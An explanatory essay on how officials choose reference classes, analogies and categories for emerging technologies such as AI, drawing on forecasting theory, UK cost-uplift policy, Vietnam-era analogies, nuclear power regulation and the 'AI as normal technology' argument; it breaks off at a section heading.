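# How policymakers group emerging technologies, and what the grouping does to perceived risk

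## What a reference class is and why the choice matters

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to base predictions on. Insurers and engineers use reference classes daily. Officials judging an emerging technology use them too, often without calling them that. They have little direct evidence about what effects the technology will have, so they group it with older technologies whose effects they know. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits into several such groups, and the effects officials expect from it depend on which group they choose.

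A large language model is an AI system that learns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, draft documents and write computer code. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, the UK government's 2025 programme for getting economic growth out of AI, presents such systems as a source of huge productivity gains. The same government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 repeats that hope, but also lists harms that highly capable models might cause: convincing disinformation, easier fraud and cyber attacks, lost jobs and the resulting loss of tax revenue, and perhaps an arms race between states. UK officials call an event that needs an emergency response an acute risk, and a long-term challenge that wears the country down a chronic one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) confirmed that the 2025 National Risk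 Register classified AI as a chronic risk.

The third setting is the United States, where the White House science office revised its list of critical and emerging technologies in August 2026. The revision cut the list from 18 headings to 14, as CADE reported in *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*. The list is an appendix to the *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026). Large language models appear under "AI and autonomy", a few headings away from lasers, particle beams and hypersonic missiles. The White House tells agencies to concentrate on keeping the United States in the lead. It doesn't estimate the likelihood or size of harm for any entry, and the only danger a reader could infer is that of falling behind.

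All three offices described the same model, but they had different jobs to do, and an economic plan can reasonably cover productivity. A description becomes misleading when someone takes it out of context and treats it as an estimate of how dangerous the technology is.

### Base rates and the problem of choosing a class

The base rate is the proportion of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome. Reasoning from a base rate means applying that proportion to a new case. If a proportion *p* of class F had outcome G, and the new case belongs to F, then its chance of having outcome G is *p*.

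The weak point is "a member of F", because every case belongs to many classes, and each gives a different probability. This is called the reference class problem. Suppose a passenger wants to know how likely an aircraft is to crash. To use invented numbers, all aircraft together crash once in two million flights, this make once in one million, and this airline's fleet once in four million. All three frequencies are correct and the aircraft belongs to all three classes, so the passenger has three answers. Narrowing the class to this make as flown by this airline may not help, because the record may then cover so few flights that it contains no crashes, and a base rate of zero is not credible.

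John Venn, the English logician, described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*. He asked whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. A mortality table for Englishmen of fifty gives a different figure from a table for people with tuberculosis. Since Smith has an indefinite number of properties, he belongs to an indefinite number of classes, and Venn saw nothing in Smith himself to determine which one to use.

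In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, proposed a working rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule is sensible but does not settle the aircraft case. The make and the airline each define a class narrower than "all aircraft", but neither class contains the other, and it takes judgement to decide how many flights make a statistic reliable.

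Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that variants of the problem affect versions of the other main interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. He proposes making all probability conditional. "How likely is this aircraft to crash?" is then an incomplete question until the speaker adds "given that it is of this make" or "given that this airline flies it". That removes the puzzle about which number is the true one. But Hájek concedes that a person deciding whether to board still has to choose what to condition on, and a century and a half of work has produced no uniquely right class for making that choice.

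Some reference classes are better than others. With data on enough flights, an analyst can show that an aircraft's safety depends on its make but not on the colour of its seats. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that someone who makes predictions about many individuals at once can use purely statistical tools to reduce the problem, though these tools cannot solve it for one individual. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million policies, but they cannot settle which class an official should use for one new technology.

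### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named two ways of forecasting, the inside view and the outside view. A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the details of the case, such as the plan, the team and the obstacles people can think of. A forecaster who takes the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes how the distinction came to him. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, he had everyone write down how long the draft would still take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could recall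 none that had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier, with the same knowledge, Fox had written down roughly two years like everyone else. The team carried on, and the book took eight years.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this one instance "surely a fluke", and Fox's survey consisted of a few recollections. He argues only that a properly chosen class gives a rough estimate, which forecasters should then adjust using what they know about the specific case.

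Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, later extended the point to organisations. They argue that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. This makes managers too optimistic about their plans, because they base their forecasts on the plans themselves, and too timid about risk, because they look at each gamble alone and forget that losses and gains even out over many gambles.

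### How the UK government made the outside view a procedure

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, turned the idea into a method that a ministry can apply. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps. First, the forecaster picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Second, the forecaster finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, meaning how many projects ran over budget and by how much. Third, the forecaster places the new project within that distribution, without trying to predict the specific events, such as a strike or the discovery of a buried sewer, that will delay the work.

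In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more and rail projects 44.7% more, and forecasts did not improve over seventy years. He doubts that poor data explain this, since honest technical errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. He blames optimism and promoters who deliberately understate costs to win funding.

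In 2003 the Treasury told UK departments to correct for such optimism with data from past projects. The Department for Transport commissioned Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to work out the corrections. From 2004, local authorities that wanted money for a large scheme had to add an "uplift" to their cost estimate. The size of the uplift depended on the project's reference class and on how sure the funder wanted to be of staying within budget.

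| Class | Completed projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

The first recorded use came in October 2004. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh put its cost at about £320 million, a base of £255 million plus a 25% allowance for things going wrong. The consultants Ove Arup, reviewing the figures for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts to the base instead. They calculated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of covering the cost and one of £400 million an 80% chance, and they judged the promoters' estimate optimistic.

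The choice of class matters even here. The guidance classes guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects. To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, a scheme estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £132 million as a road project and £157 million as a rail project. But the department had grounds for these boundaries, because its advisers had used statistical tests and other analyses to check that projects within each class carried a similar risk of overrun.

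The method is still official policy. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* requires the adjustment to take an "outside view" based on similar projects. Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* has since added more finished projects to each class.

### When the method works

Roads suit this treatment partly because there are so many of them. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending, explains a cautious cost estimate as lining up comparable roads from cheapest to most expensive and taking the one nine-tenths of the way along. That is easy with 172 roads, but two are too few to have one at that point.

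Cost is also a measured outcome. Two auditors who disagree about whether a bridge was a good idea can still agree on what the government budgeted for it and what it paid, but there are no comparable records for "harm to society."

The causes of the errors also have to be stable. Forecasts had not improved in seventy years, which is embarrassing for planners but makes the method work, because whatever led people to underestimate the cost of railways was evidently still present when Flyvbjerg counted the overruns. If forecasters had been improving quickly, or if railways had been turning into something else, the old overruns would have been a poor guide to new ones.

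The forecast is less reliable when these conditions are only weakly met. For IT systems, the 2004 guidance gave only a range of uplifts from 10% to 200%, with no underlying distribution. The method also fell short on High Speed 2, an unusually large British railway, even though transport is its most established use. An LSE (London School of Economics) blog post compares the initial estimate for the railway's main civil construction, £5,751 million, with the £10,667 million that auditors found in 2020. This increase of about 85% is well above the largest adjustment in the Treasury's guidance for civil engineering.

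Flyvbjerg grants that a forecast based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. HM Treasury similarly warns that its ranges often fail to capture tail risks, which are rare events with extreme costs, such as a pandemic. Its progress report, *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, lists the manual's ineffectiveness at assessing "transformational change" among the problems to fix.

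### Counting cases, drawing an analogy, assigning a category

Officials do three things that can all pass for reference class forecasting, and the differences matter a good deal for AI.

Analysts sometimes count past cases. An analyst who records the overruns on 46 finished rail projects can calculate how often such projects overrun, and a critic can check that frequency by asking which projects are missing.

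Policymakers far more often draw an analogy with one familiar case than use a reference class. An official who likens AI to electricity may conclude that its effects will arrive slowly, as factories and offices reorganize around it. Another who likens it to nuclear weapons may conclude that states should negotiate inspections. Either comparison can help by drawing attention to a mechanism that might carry over, but neither provides a rate. A single case shows that an outcome is possible, but not whether it happens one time in two or one time in a thousand.

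Policymakers also assign technologies to categories. A category is the heading under which a government places a technology in a list, register, law or department, and it determines practical matters such as which rules apply and who is in charge. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the definitions in a statute set the scope of the law and of the agency's authority to enforce it. It uses US export controls in the 1990s to show how this can go wrong. Officials defined a "high-performance computer" by a speed threshold, but ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The threshold had legal force throughout, but it was not an estimate of how often exported computers did harm.

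The three practices overlap. The Institute for Law & AI argues that even a neutral-looking term for AI can carry an analogy into policy, because any definition singles out some features of the technology as important. Readers can also mistake a category for a count. A reader who finds language models on the same list as hypersonic missiles may suppose that someone has compared their track records, when the White House has only judged that both are, or may become, critical to national security. Only counting yields a frequency, and none of the three official descriptions of the language model was based on a count of how comparable technologies turned out.

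### Why transformative AI has no completed case

Much of the argument about grouping concerns AI more powerful than anything with a track record. This is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) traces this sense to the analyst Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 wrote of a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" those revolutions. Other writers have used "transformative" more loosely, for radical changes in wealth or power, or for any AI that goes beyond narrow tasks but falls short of superintelligence. The looser senses would include far more cases, so it matters which sense a forecaster means.

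There are no past cases of transformative AI in the strict sense, because the definition depends on AI's effect on society. Even a model that outperforms every expert would not qualify until it had led to a societal transition. Officials can count language models' sales, errors and accidents, but that record covers only AI that has not produced such a transition. If one has already begun, it is unfinished, so its outcome cannot yet be counted.

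A forecaster who wants a base rate, for instance to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, therefore has to widen the class. A slightly wider class covers changes of the required size from any cause, but it has only two members, the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution, which were thousands of years apart. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard the industrial revolution's break in the long-run trends of output and military power as unique in human history. A still wider class covers general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which are used across most of the economy and depend on that wide adoption for their effects. There are enough of these to compare, but in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's reading, none of them alone remade civilisation as farming did. Nuclear weapons belong in a different class because they profoundly changed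 war and diplomacy but not most of the economy. Each wider class includes more cases, but they are less similar to AI and therefore less informative.

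## How officials decide which category a technology belongs to

Officials can seldom count past cases of a new technology, so they usually choose its category in other ways. They compare the technology with something they remember, define the problem it poses in terms of a policy they already run, or look for a statute or department that covers something similar. Companies, agencies and campaigners press for whichever category suits them. Scholars have studied such comparisons most closely in decisions about war, because governments eventually release the decision-makers' private papers.

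### Reasoning from a remembered case

In 1965 US President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send a large army to defend South Vietnam against communist forces. Officials kept comparing the situation to three earlier events. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war, but a larger war began a year later. In Korea in 1950, American-led troops drove back a communist invasion of the South. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces defeated a French garrison, and France gave up its colony. *Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) draws on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that these comparisons shaped the decision itself.

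Khong's theory is that policymakers use an analogy to perform six diagnostic tasks: judging what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake, what response the earlier case suggests, whether that response would succeed, whether it would be morally right, and what dangers it would bring.

Officials could answer all six questions by comparing Vietnam to Korea. An official who made this comparison saw a communist state attacking its neighbour, where a critic might see a civil war. The stakes seemed high because a communist victory would encourage attacks elsewhere. The official would therefore favour sending troops, believing that this would probably work because it had saved South Korea, and that it was right because it defended a victim of aggression. The danger was that China might intervene, as it had in Korea in late 1950 when American-led forces approached its border.

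Munich mostly affected officials' sense of the stakes. According to Record's *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (1998), American leaders concluded from it that giving way to an aggressor invites more aggression and leads to a later war on worse terms. This gave them a reason to fight but little idea of how. In July 1965 Johnson raised American troop numbers to 125,000, but he refused to call up the reserves and kept the bombing of North Vietnam limited, although military advisers wanted more. Khong argues that the Korean War explains this middle course of using enough force to save the South but not so much that China would join in.

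The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials at Harvard how to use such comparisons more carefully. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends a short written test. Before acting on an analogy, officials should write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. Then they should list the likenesses between the two cases in one column and the differences in another. The test is meant to slow people down when a comparison seems obvious. Neustadt and May write that when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the analogy with the 1930s was "irresistible" and everyone agreed on its lesson.

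They also discuss the US swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. Early that year, a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine flu that resembled the virus then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated. No pandemic came, and officials stopped the programme that December after some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. A list of similarities to 1918 would have included the type of virus and the death of a healthy young man. But doctors in 1976 had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients in 1918, and weeks went by without the virus spreading beyond the base.

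Two of Johnson's officials listed differences between Vietnam and earlier wars. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, set out how Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, many allies, a stable local government, a population still willing to fight and an open invasion to repel. It had none of these in Vietnam. The following June McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, set out how the American position differed from that of France before its defeat in Vietnam. Bundy wrote that France had been a colonial power with a divided public and unstable governments, and that the United States was not. Ball wanted to stay out of a land war and Bundy favoured escalation, so each listed the differences that counted against an analogy he already disliked.

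Differences alone can't refute an analogy, because any two events differ. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today's U.S.-China Rivalry* cites the historian David Hackett Fischer's remark that a "perfect analogy" is a contradiction in terms. A difference counts against an analogy when it weakens the reason for expecting the same result, as the differences Ball pointed out did. If American troops had succeeded in Korea partly because they were supporting a stable government, their success there was poor evidence of how they would do in a country without one.

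### How the category defines the problem

An official who chooses a category also chooses what counts as a problem and what would count as solving it. The political scientist John Kingdon illustrated this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) with public transport for disabled people. If officials treat it as a transport matter, the aim is to get people where they need to go at a reasonable cost, and a city can do that with subsidised taxis or minibuses that collect passengers from home. If they treat it as a civil rights matter, a separate service is part of the discrimination, so the city has to put lifts in its subway stations and on its buses, which can cost far more.

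American policy went back and forth between the two categories. A 1973 law banned discrimination against disabled people in programmes that received federal money, and in 1979 the Department of Transportation used it to require accessible buses and subways. Transit operators sued, and in 1981 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise such a costly requirement. The department went back to letting cities provide special services instead. Congress settled the matter in the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which required both accessible new buses and door-to-door services for people who could not use them. A government can evidently keep an issue in two categories at once if it is willing to pay for both.

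Disability itself was changing category in these years. *Government Policy Toward Handicapped Individuals* describes a developing consensus that a handicap is a social problem rather than a health problem. An issue can change category even when the facts stay the same. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on how policies change, Cairney (2011) notes that poverty in the United States became a public issue in the 1960s although conditions had not worsened. People had come to see it as something government could remedy rather than as a private misfortune. Cairney also notes that governments tend to restrict tobacco when they treat it as a health issue and to support the industry when they treat it as an economic one.

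### How a changed image moves an issue to other institutions

The category can also determine who makes the decisions. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) followed eight issues, including civilian nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco, through the twentieth century. They tracked press coverage, congressional activity, interest groups and regulation. In their terms, an issue's policy image is how people understand and discuss it, and a venue is an institution with authority to decide on it. Their theory is that a new image brings in new venues, whose members then reinforce that image.

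Nuclear power is their fullest case. In 1955 Americans expected "atoms for peace" to make electricity "too cheap to meter". Congress had made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating the industry, and a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw it. Cairney recounts that once the early enthusiasm faded, the press and public left the details to experts, federal agencies and a few members of Congress. Reactors seemed a technical subject, which helped these insiders because outsiders had neither the expertise nor the inclination to take part.

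In the late 1960s environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists began to question the safety of nuclear power and took their doubts to public hearings on reactor licences. By the 1970s negative articles about nuclear power were starting to outnumber positive ones. A 1969 environmental law gave opponents another way to challenge reactors. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the commission had to weigh environmental effects when it licensed reactors. More congressional committees took up the subject, and their members had less reason than the old insiders to protect the industry.

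Soon afterwards, Congress split the commission's work between a new safety regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a research agency covering all kinds of energy. The old commission disbanded in 1975, according to a history on the regulator's website. Reformers first had to "disarm" the Joint Committee, which had long obstructed reorganisations that might slow atomic development, according to a passage quoted by Atomic Insights, a blog on nuclear energy. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

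It is hard to say how much of this the change of image caused. Reactors cost far more than utilities had expected, and electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so orders would probably have fallen anyway. The environmental movement also emerged just as utilities were ordering reactors in record numbers, which gave it more to object to. But the cost of reactors doesn't explain why courts and additional committees gained a say over nuclear power, which Baumgartner and Jones explain more convincingly. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applied their model to Britain, found some support for it and some weaknesses.

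Cairney reports that the costs of the nuclear programme took about twenty years to be recognised, by which time governments could not easily reverse it. Opponents of pesticides needed about ten years to break down the arrangements that post-war enthusiasm had produced. An agency created while public attention is high tends to outlast that attention, and goes on treating the technology as its founders did.

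### Maas's five stages

Most of these cases concern technologies that had already reached the market. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, legal scholar Matthijs Maas reviews research on analogies in technology policy and distinguishes five stages at which they have an effect, beginning before a technology reaches the market. He also collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a tool, an alien, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity.

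| Stage | What an analogy can influence | A case from Maas's review |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | What engineers build and investors fund | Engineers kept working on electric cars through an industry downturn partly because they thought of them as computers on wheels |
| Study of effects | Which disciplines examine the technology | Legal scholars engaged more with software after comparing code to legal text |
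| Regulatory agenda | Whether officials take up the issue at all | Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by stressing the injuries, but had less success with "killer robots" |
| Policymaking | Which dangers and remedies officials consider | People debating nanotechnology compared it to asbestos and to genetically modified organisms |
| Legislation and courts | Which existing rules apply | American judges compared search engines to newspaper editorials |

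The Soviet Union is a stranger example of the first stage. In the early 1950s, official campaigns denounced cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet scientists came to treat computers as tools to think with rather than machines that might think. The Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. Yet according to Maas, the early development of Soviet computers hardly suffered, because the state and the military wanted them.

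Cyberspace is Maas's clearest case of an analogy that changed an organisation. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof has pointed out that what people call the internet matters a great deal. An "information superhighway" sounds like national infrastructure that the federal government would fund and regulate, whereas "cyberspace" could be a new frontier or one more territory for states to control. For over a decade the US military treated cyberspace as a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, which made defending it seem like a military job. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Maas as arguing that this language helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command. The language can't have been the only cause, because malicious software got into classified military networks in 2008, and that alone gave the Pentagon a strong reason to reorganise.

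People who debated nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, could compare it to asbestos or to genetically modified crops, and each comparison drew attention to a different risk. Asbestos was a useful material whose fibres turned out to cause fatal lung disease decades after people breathed them in, so that comparison would lead people to look for harm to workers and fund toxicology. European consumers had revolted against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and anyone thinking of those would worry about public trust. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended both toxicity research and early public dialogue in their 2004 report on nanotechnology for the UK government.

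Scientists could test the asbestos comparison because it rested on a mechanism. Some carbon nanotubes are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. In a pilot experiment published in 2008, Craig Poland and colleagues put nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The comparison therefore held for one shape of carbon nanotube and gave no reason to fear nanotechnology in general. Scientists could not run a similar experiment on the comparison with modified crops, because it was a prediction about how the public would react.

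### Why law favours the nearest familiar category

Lawyers and judges have particular reasons to put a new technology in an old category. In common law countries such as Britain and the United States, judges decide cases largely by comparing them with earlier ones. Maas adds that people are more comfortable with frames they know, and that stretching an existing law usually takes less work than writing a new one. It also lets legislators avoid reopening a compromise that was hard to reach. This last reason matters most in international law, where amending a treaty can take years and governments often prefer to argue that the old text already covers the new case.

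The choice of category can be worth a great deal of money. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. If courts decide that an AI chatbot resembles a search engine, its maker may also be protected, but if they decide that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker is liable for false or unlawful statements. Both views have some basis, since a chatbot retrieves information and also composes sentences.

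A legislature's existing powers have a similar effect. The European Union (EU) can pass laws to keep its single market working, and it had used that power for decades to set safety rules for products such as toys and machinery. It took the same approach when it drafted the AI Act, its general law on AI. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (Boine, 2026) traces the Act's content to scandals from about 2016 onwards. Amazon had developed a recruitment tool that marked down women's CVs, and the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection system had wrongly accused thousands of families of cheating on childcare benefits. The Act's high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Boine compares the list to a catalogue of those scandals.

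ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the Act was well advanced. It had no single purpose, so it did not fit a law organised by use. Legislators turned to researchers who worried about the most capable systems and believed that capability grows predictably with the computation used in training. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

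Boine concludes that the law now combines two ideas of what AI is and misses systems that fit neither. Companion chatbots are one example. They may be dangerous to a vulnerable teenager, but they need relatively little computation, and companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### Who gains from a category

Those who stand to gain or lose from how a technology is categorised try to influence the choice. Social media firms have long insisted that they are technology companies, not media companies, and Maas notes that this distinction can decide which rules apply to them. In the copyright suits against makers of AI image generators, the plaintiffs called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of artists' work. Some critics of the suits instead compared the programs to an art inspector who measures every picture in a gallery. Their comparison had a technical basis,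 since the models do not store such copies, but it also favoured the companies.

Agencies and campaigners behave in much the same way. The armed forces gained work when officials came to see the internet as a domain of war. Groups that lose in one institution look for another whose members see the issue differently, which political scientists call venue shopping. American environmental groups did this in the 1960s. After losing regulatory decisions within the federal executive, they appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved before. Those members helped pass the 1969 environmental law that opponents of nuclear power later used.

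Interested parties also helped to spread the comparison between AI and the space race. In 2016 and 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat two of the world's best players at the board game Go. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google China, called these matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. A congressional commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, reported in 2021 that the United States was unprepared and recommended large federal investment in chip factories. Boine argues that the Cold War story made such measures seem natural and cooperation seem naive, although China's 2017 AI plan had not mentioned the United States.

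But a category isn't wrong just because the people promoting it benefit from it, and Lee and Schmidt may well have believed what they said. Interested parties also can't make the public accept any comparison they like. The nuclear industry, for example, wanted to keep the favorable image it had in 1955 and could not.

### Telling a sincere analogy from a later justification

The standard objection to Khong is that politicians decide on other grounds and choose an analogy afterwards. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested this on the Gulf crisis in 1991, when members of Congress had to decide whether to support war against Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait. The relevant analogies were Munich, an argument for war, and Vietnam, an argument against it. They found that ideology and party determined members' choices, and that the analogies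 served mostly as justification after the fact.

Record raises a related doubt about Vietnam. Record thinks Johnson's fear of a ruinous backlash at home for being "soft on communism" if he abandoned the South mattered as much as any other factor. But Record also ranks Munich, and the related fear that one country after another would fall, as perhaps the strongest influence outside domestic politics.

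One reply is that officials also used the analogies in private, when they had nobody to persuade. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a note Johnson wrote to himself while deliberating: "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." The note is good evidence that Johnson believed the comparison, but weaker evidence that it determined his decision, since people also justify their decisions to themselves.

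Khong's better reply is that the analogies explain details of the decision that the rival explanations leave open. Fear of a backlash explains why Johnson would not withdraw, but not why he rejected the heavier bombing that the generals wanted. Worry that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea, would explain his restraint. Domestic politics could also explain why he kept the war limited, since calling up the reserves would have meant a fight in Congress that might have sunk his social programmes.

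Khong also stresses that officials kept their analogies despite criticism, as psychologists would expect of people who interpret new information through an existing belief. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich, but did not persuade him. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a president who had already decided and only wanted a justification would also have ignored Mansfield.

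Both sides may be right about the people they studied. Members of Congress in 1991 faced something close to a yes-or-no choice, in public, with their parties watching. Johnson's advisers were a small group choosing privately among several courses of action, so an analogy could influence them more. Officials deciding how to classify an unfamiliar technology are often closer to the advisers' situation, at least before parties and industries have taken positions.

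The evidence is thinner for AI than for Vietnam. Boine's account of the race with China relies largely on published reports, articles and laws, which would read much the same whether their writers believed in a new Cold War or merely found the idea useful. Dependence on chip factories in Taiwan was also a good reason to subsidise American ones, with or without the comparison to Sputnik. The AI Act allows something closer to Khong's test, because its list of high-risk uses closely follows the remembered scandals and omits companion chatbots. We would expect such a list if the drafters were reasoning from those scandals, but few people were using companion chatbots when the Commission wrote its first draft, which could also explain the omission.

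## The case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, have made the fullest case for treating AI as one more general-purpose technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread through society as electricity and the internet did, slowly and under human direction, and that governments should treat it accordingly. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean minor. They oppose the view that AI is turning into a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people at almost everything and acts on its own.

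### From invention to impact

The argument first divides what people usually call AI progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and much later they reorganise their work around them. Narayanan illustrated these stages in slides for a World Bank conference, using the electrification of factories as the example.

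| Stage | Narayanan's example from AI | Counterpart in factories | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | The electric motor | Research |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Motors and a power supply that a factory could buy | Turning a capability into a dependable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | One large motor in place of the steam engine | Learning what the tool is good for |
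| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | A building laid out around many small motors | Changing organisations, jobs and laws |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology helps or harms society when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades because people adopt technology more slowly than laboratories develop it. Their essay cites a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

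If the effects take decades, institutions have time to respond, and they can intervene at many points between the development of an AI system and its use in, say, a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend that time building resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shock without predicting which will come. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence. For example, restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power in those companies, and if AI turns out to be a normal technology, society would have accepted that concentration for no benefit.

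### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison's company opened its first central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900. Their share did not pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, some forty years after the power station opened.

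Before electricity, a steam engine turned a long shaft under the factory ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and an owner whose old mill still made money had good reason to wait.

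David was writing about computers, which by 1990 were common in American offices but had done little for measured productivity. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as the comparison with electricity had suggested it might.

The forty-year delay should not carry over to AI, because part of it came from building power stations and stringing wires, whereas AI reaches people over existing networks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), noting that households came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and dial-up connections got faster, while a new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to learn to use the tool and organisations still have to change. The factory case supports their view that these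 changes slow diffusion, but it can't be used to predict how many years the reorganisation will take with AI.

### What this grouping does to perceived risk

An official who accepts the comparison will expect the kinds of harm electricity and the internet brought, such as accidents, fraud, lost jobs and gains that go mostly to the owners. These harms build up gradually and vary by sector, and existing regulators cover most of them. For example, a medical regulator can deal with faulty diagnostic software, and a financial regulator can deal with unfair lending.

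Defences can also operate well outside the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. Asking a model for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters and browsers, which can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

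American states set up commissions to control the price of electricity, and in 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the holding companies that dominated the industry. *Prospect* magazine understates these changes when it summarises the comparison as likening AI to technologies that changed the world without a thorough overhaul of law, economics and politics. A government that takes electricity as its model should expect to create some new institutions.

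This grouping leaves extinction out of the outcomes considered in planning, almost without discussion. No technology in the group has come close to causing it, and Narayanan and Kapoor aim to describe the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range they consider possible, without estimating probabilities. But even if they are right about the median, the chance of catastrophe could be one in a hundred or one in ten, and a government might want to prepare for either. The Treasury's warning that its cost ranges miss rare and extreme events applies here too.

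As a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out, comparing AI to electricity and the internet gives no reason to oppose laws against deepfakes, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes.

### AI alarm as one more technology scare

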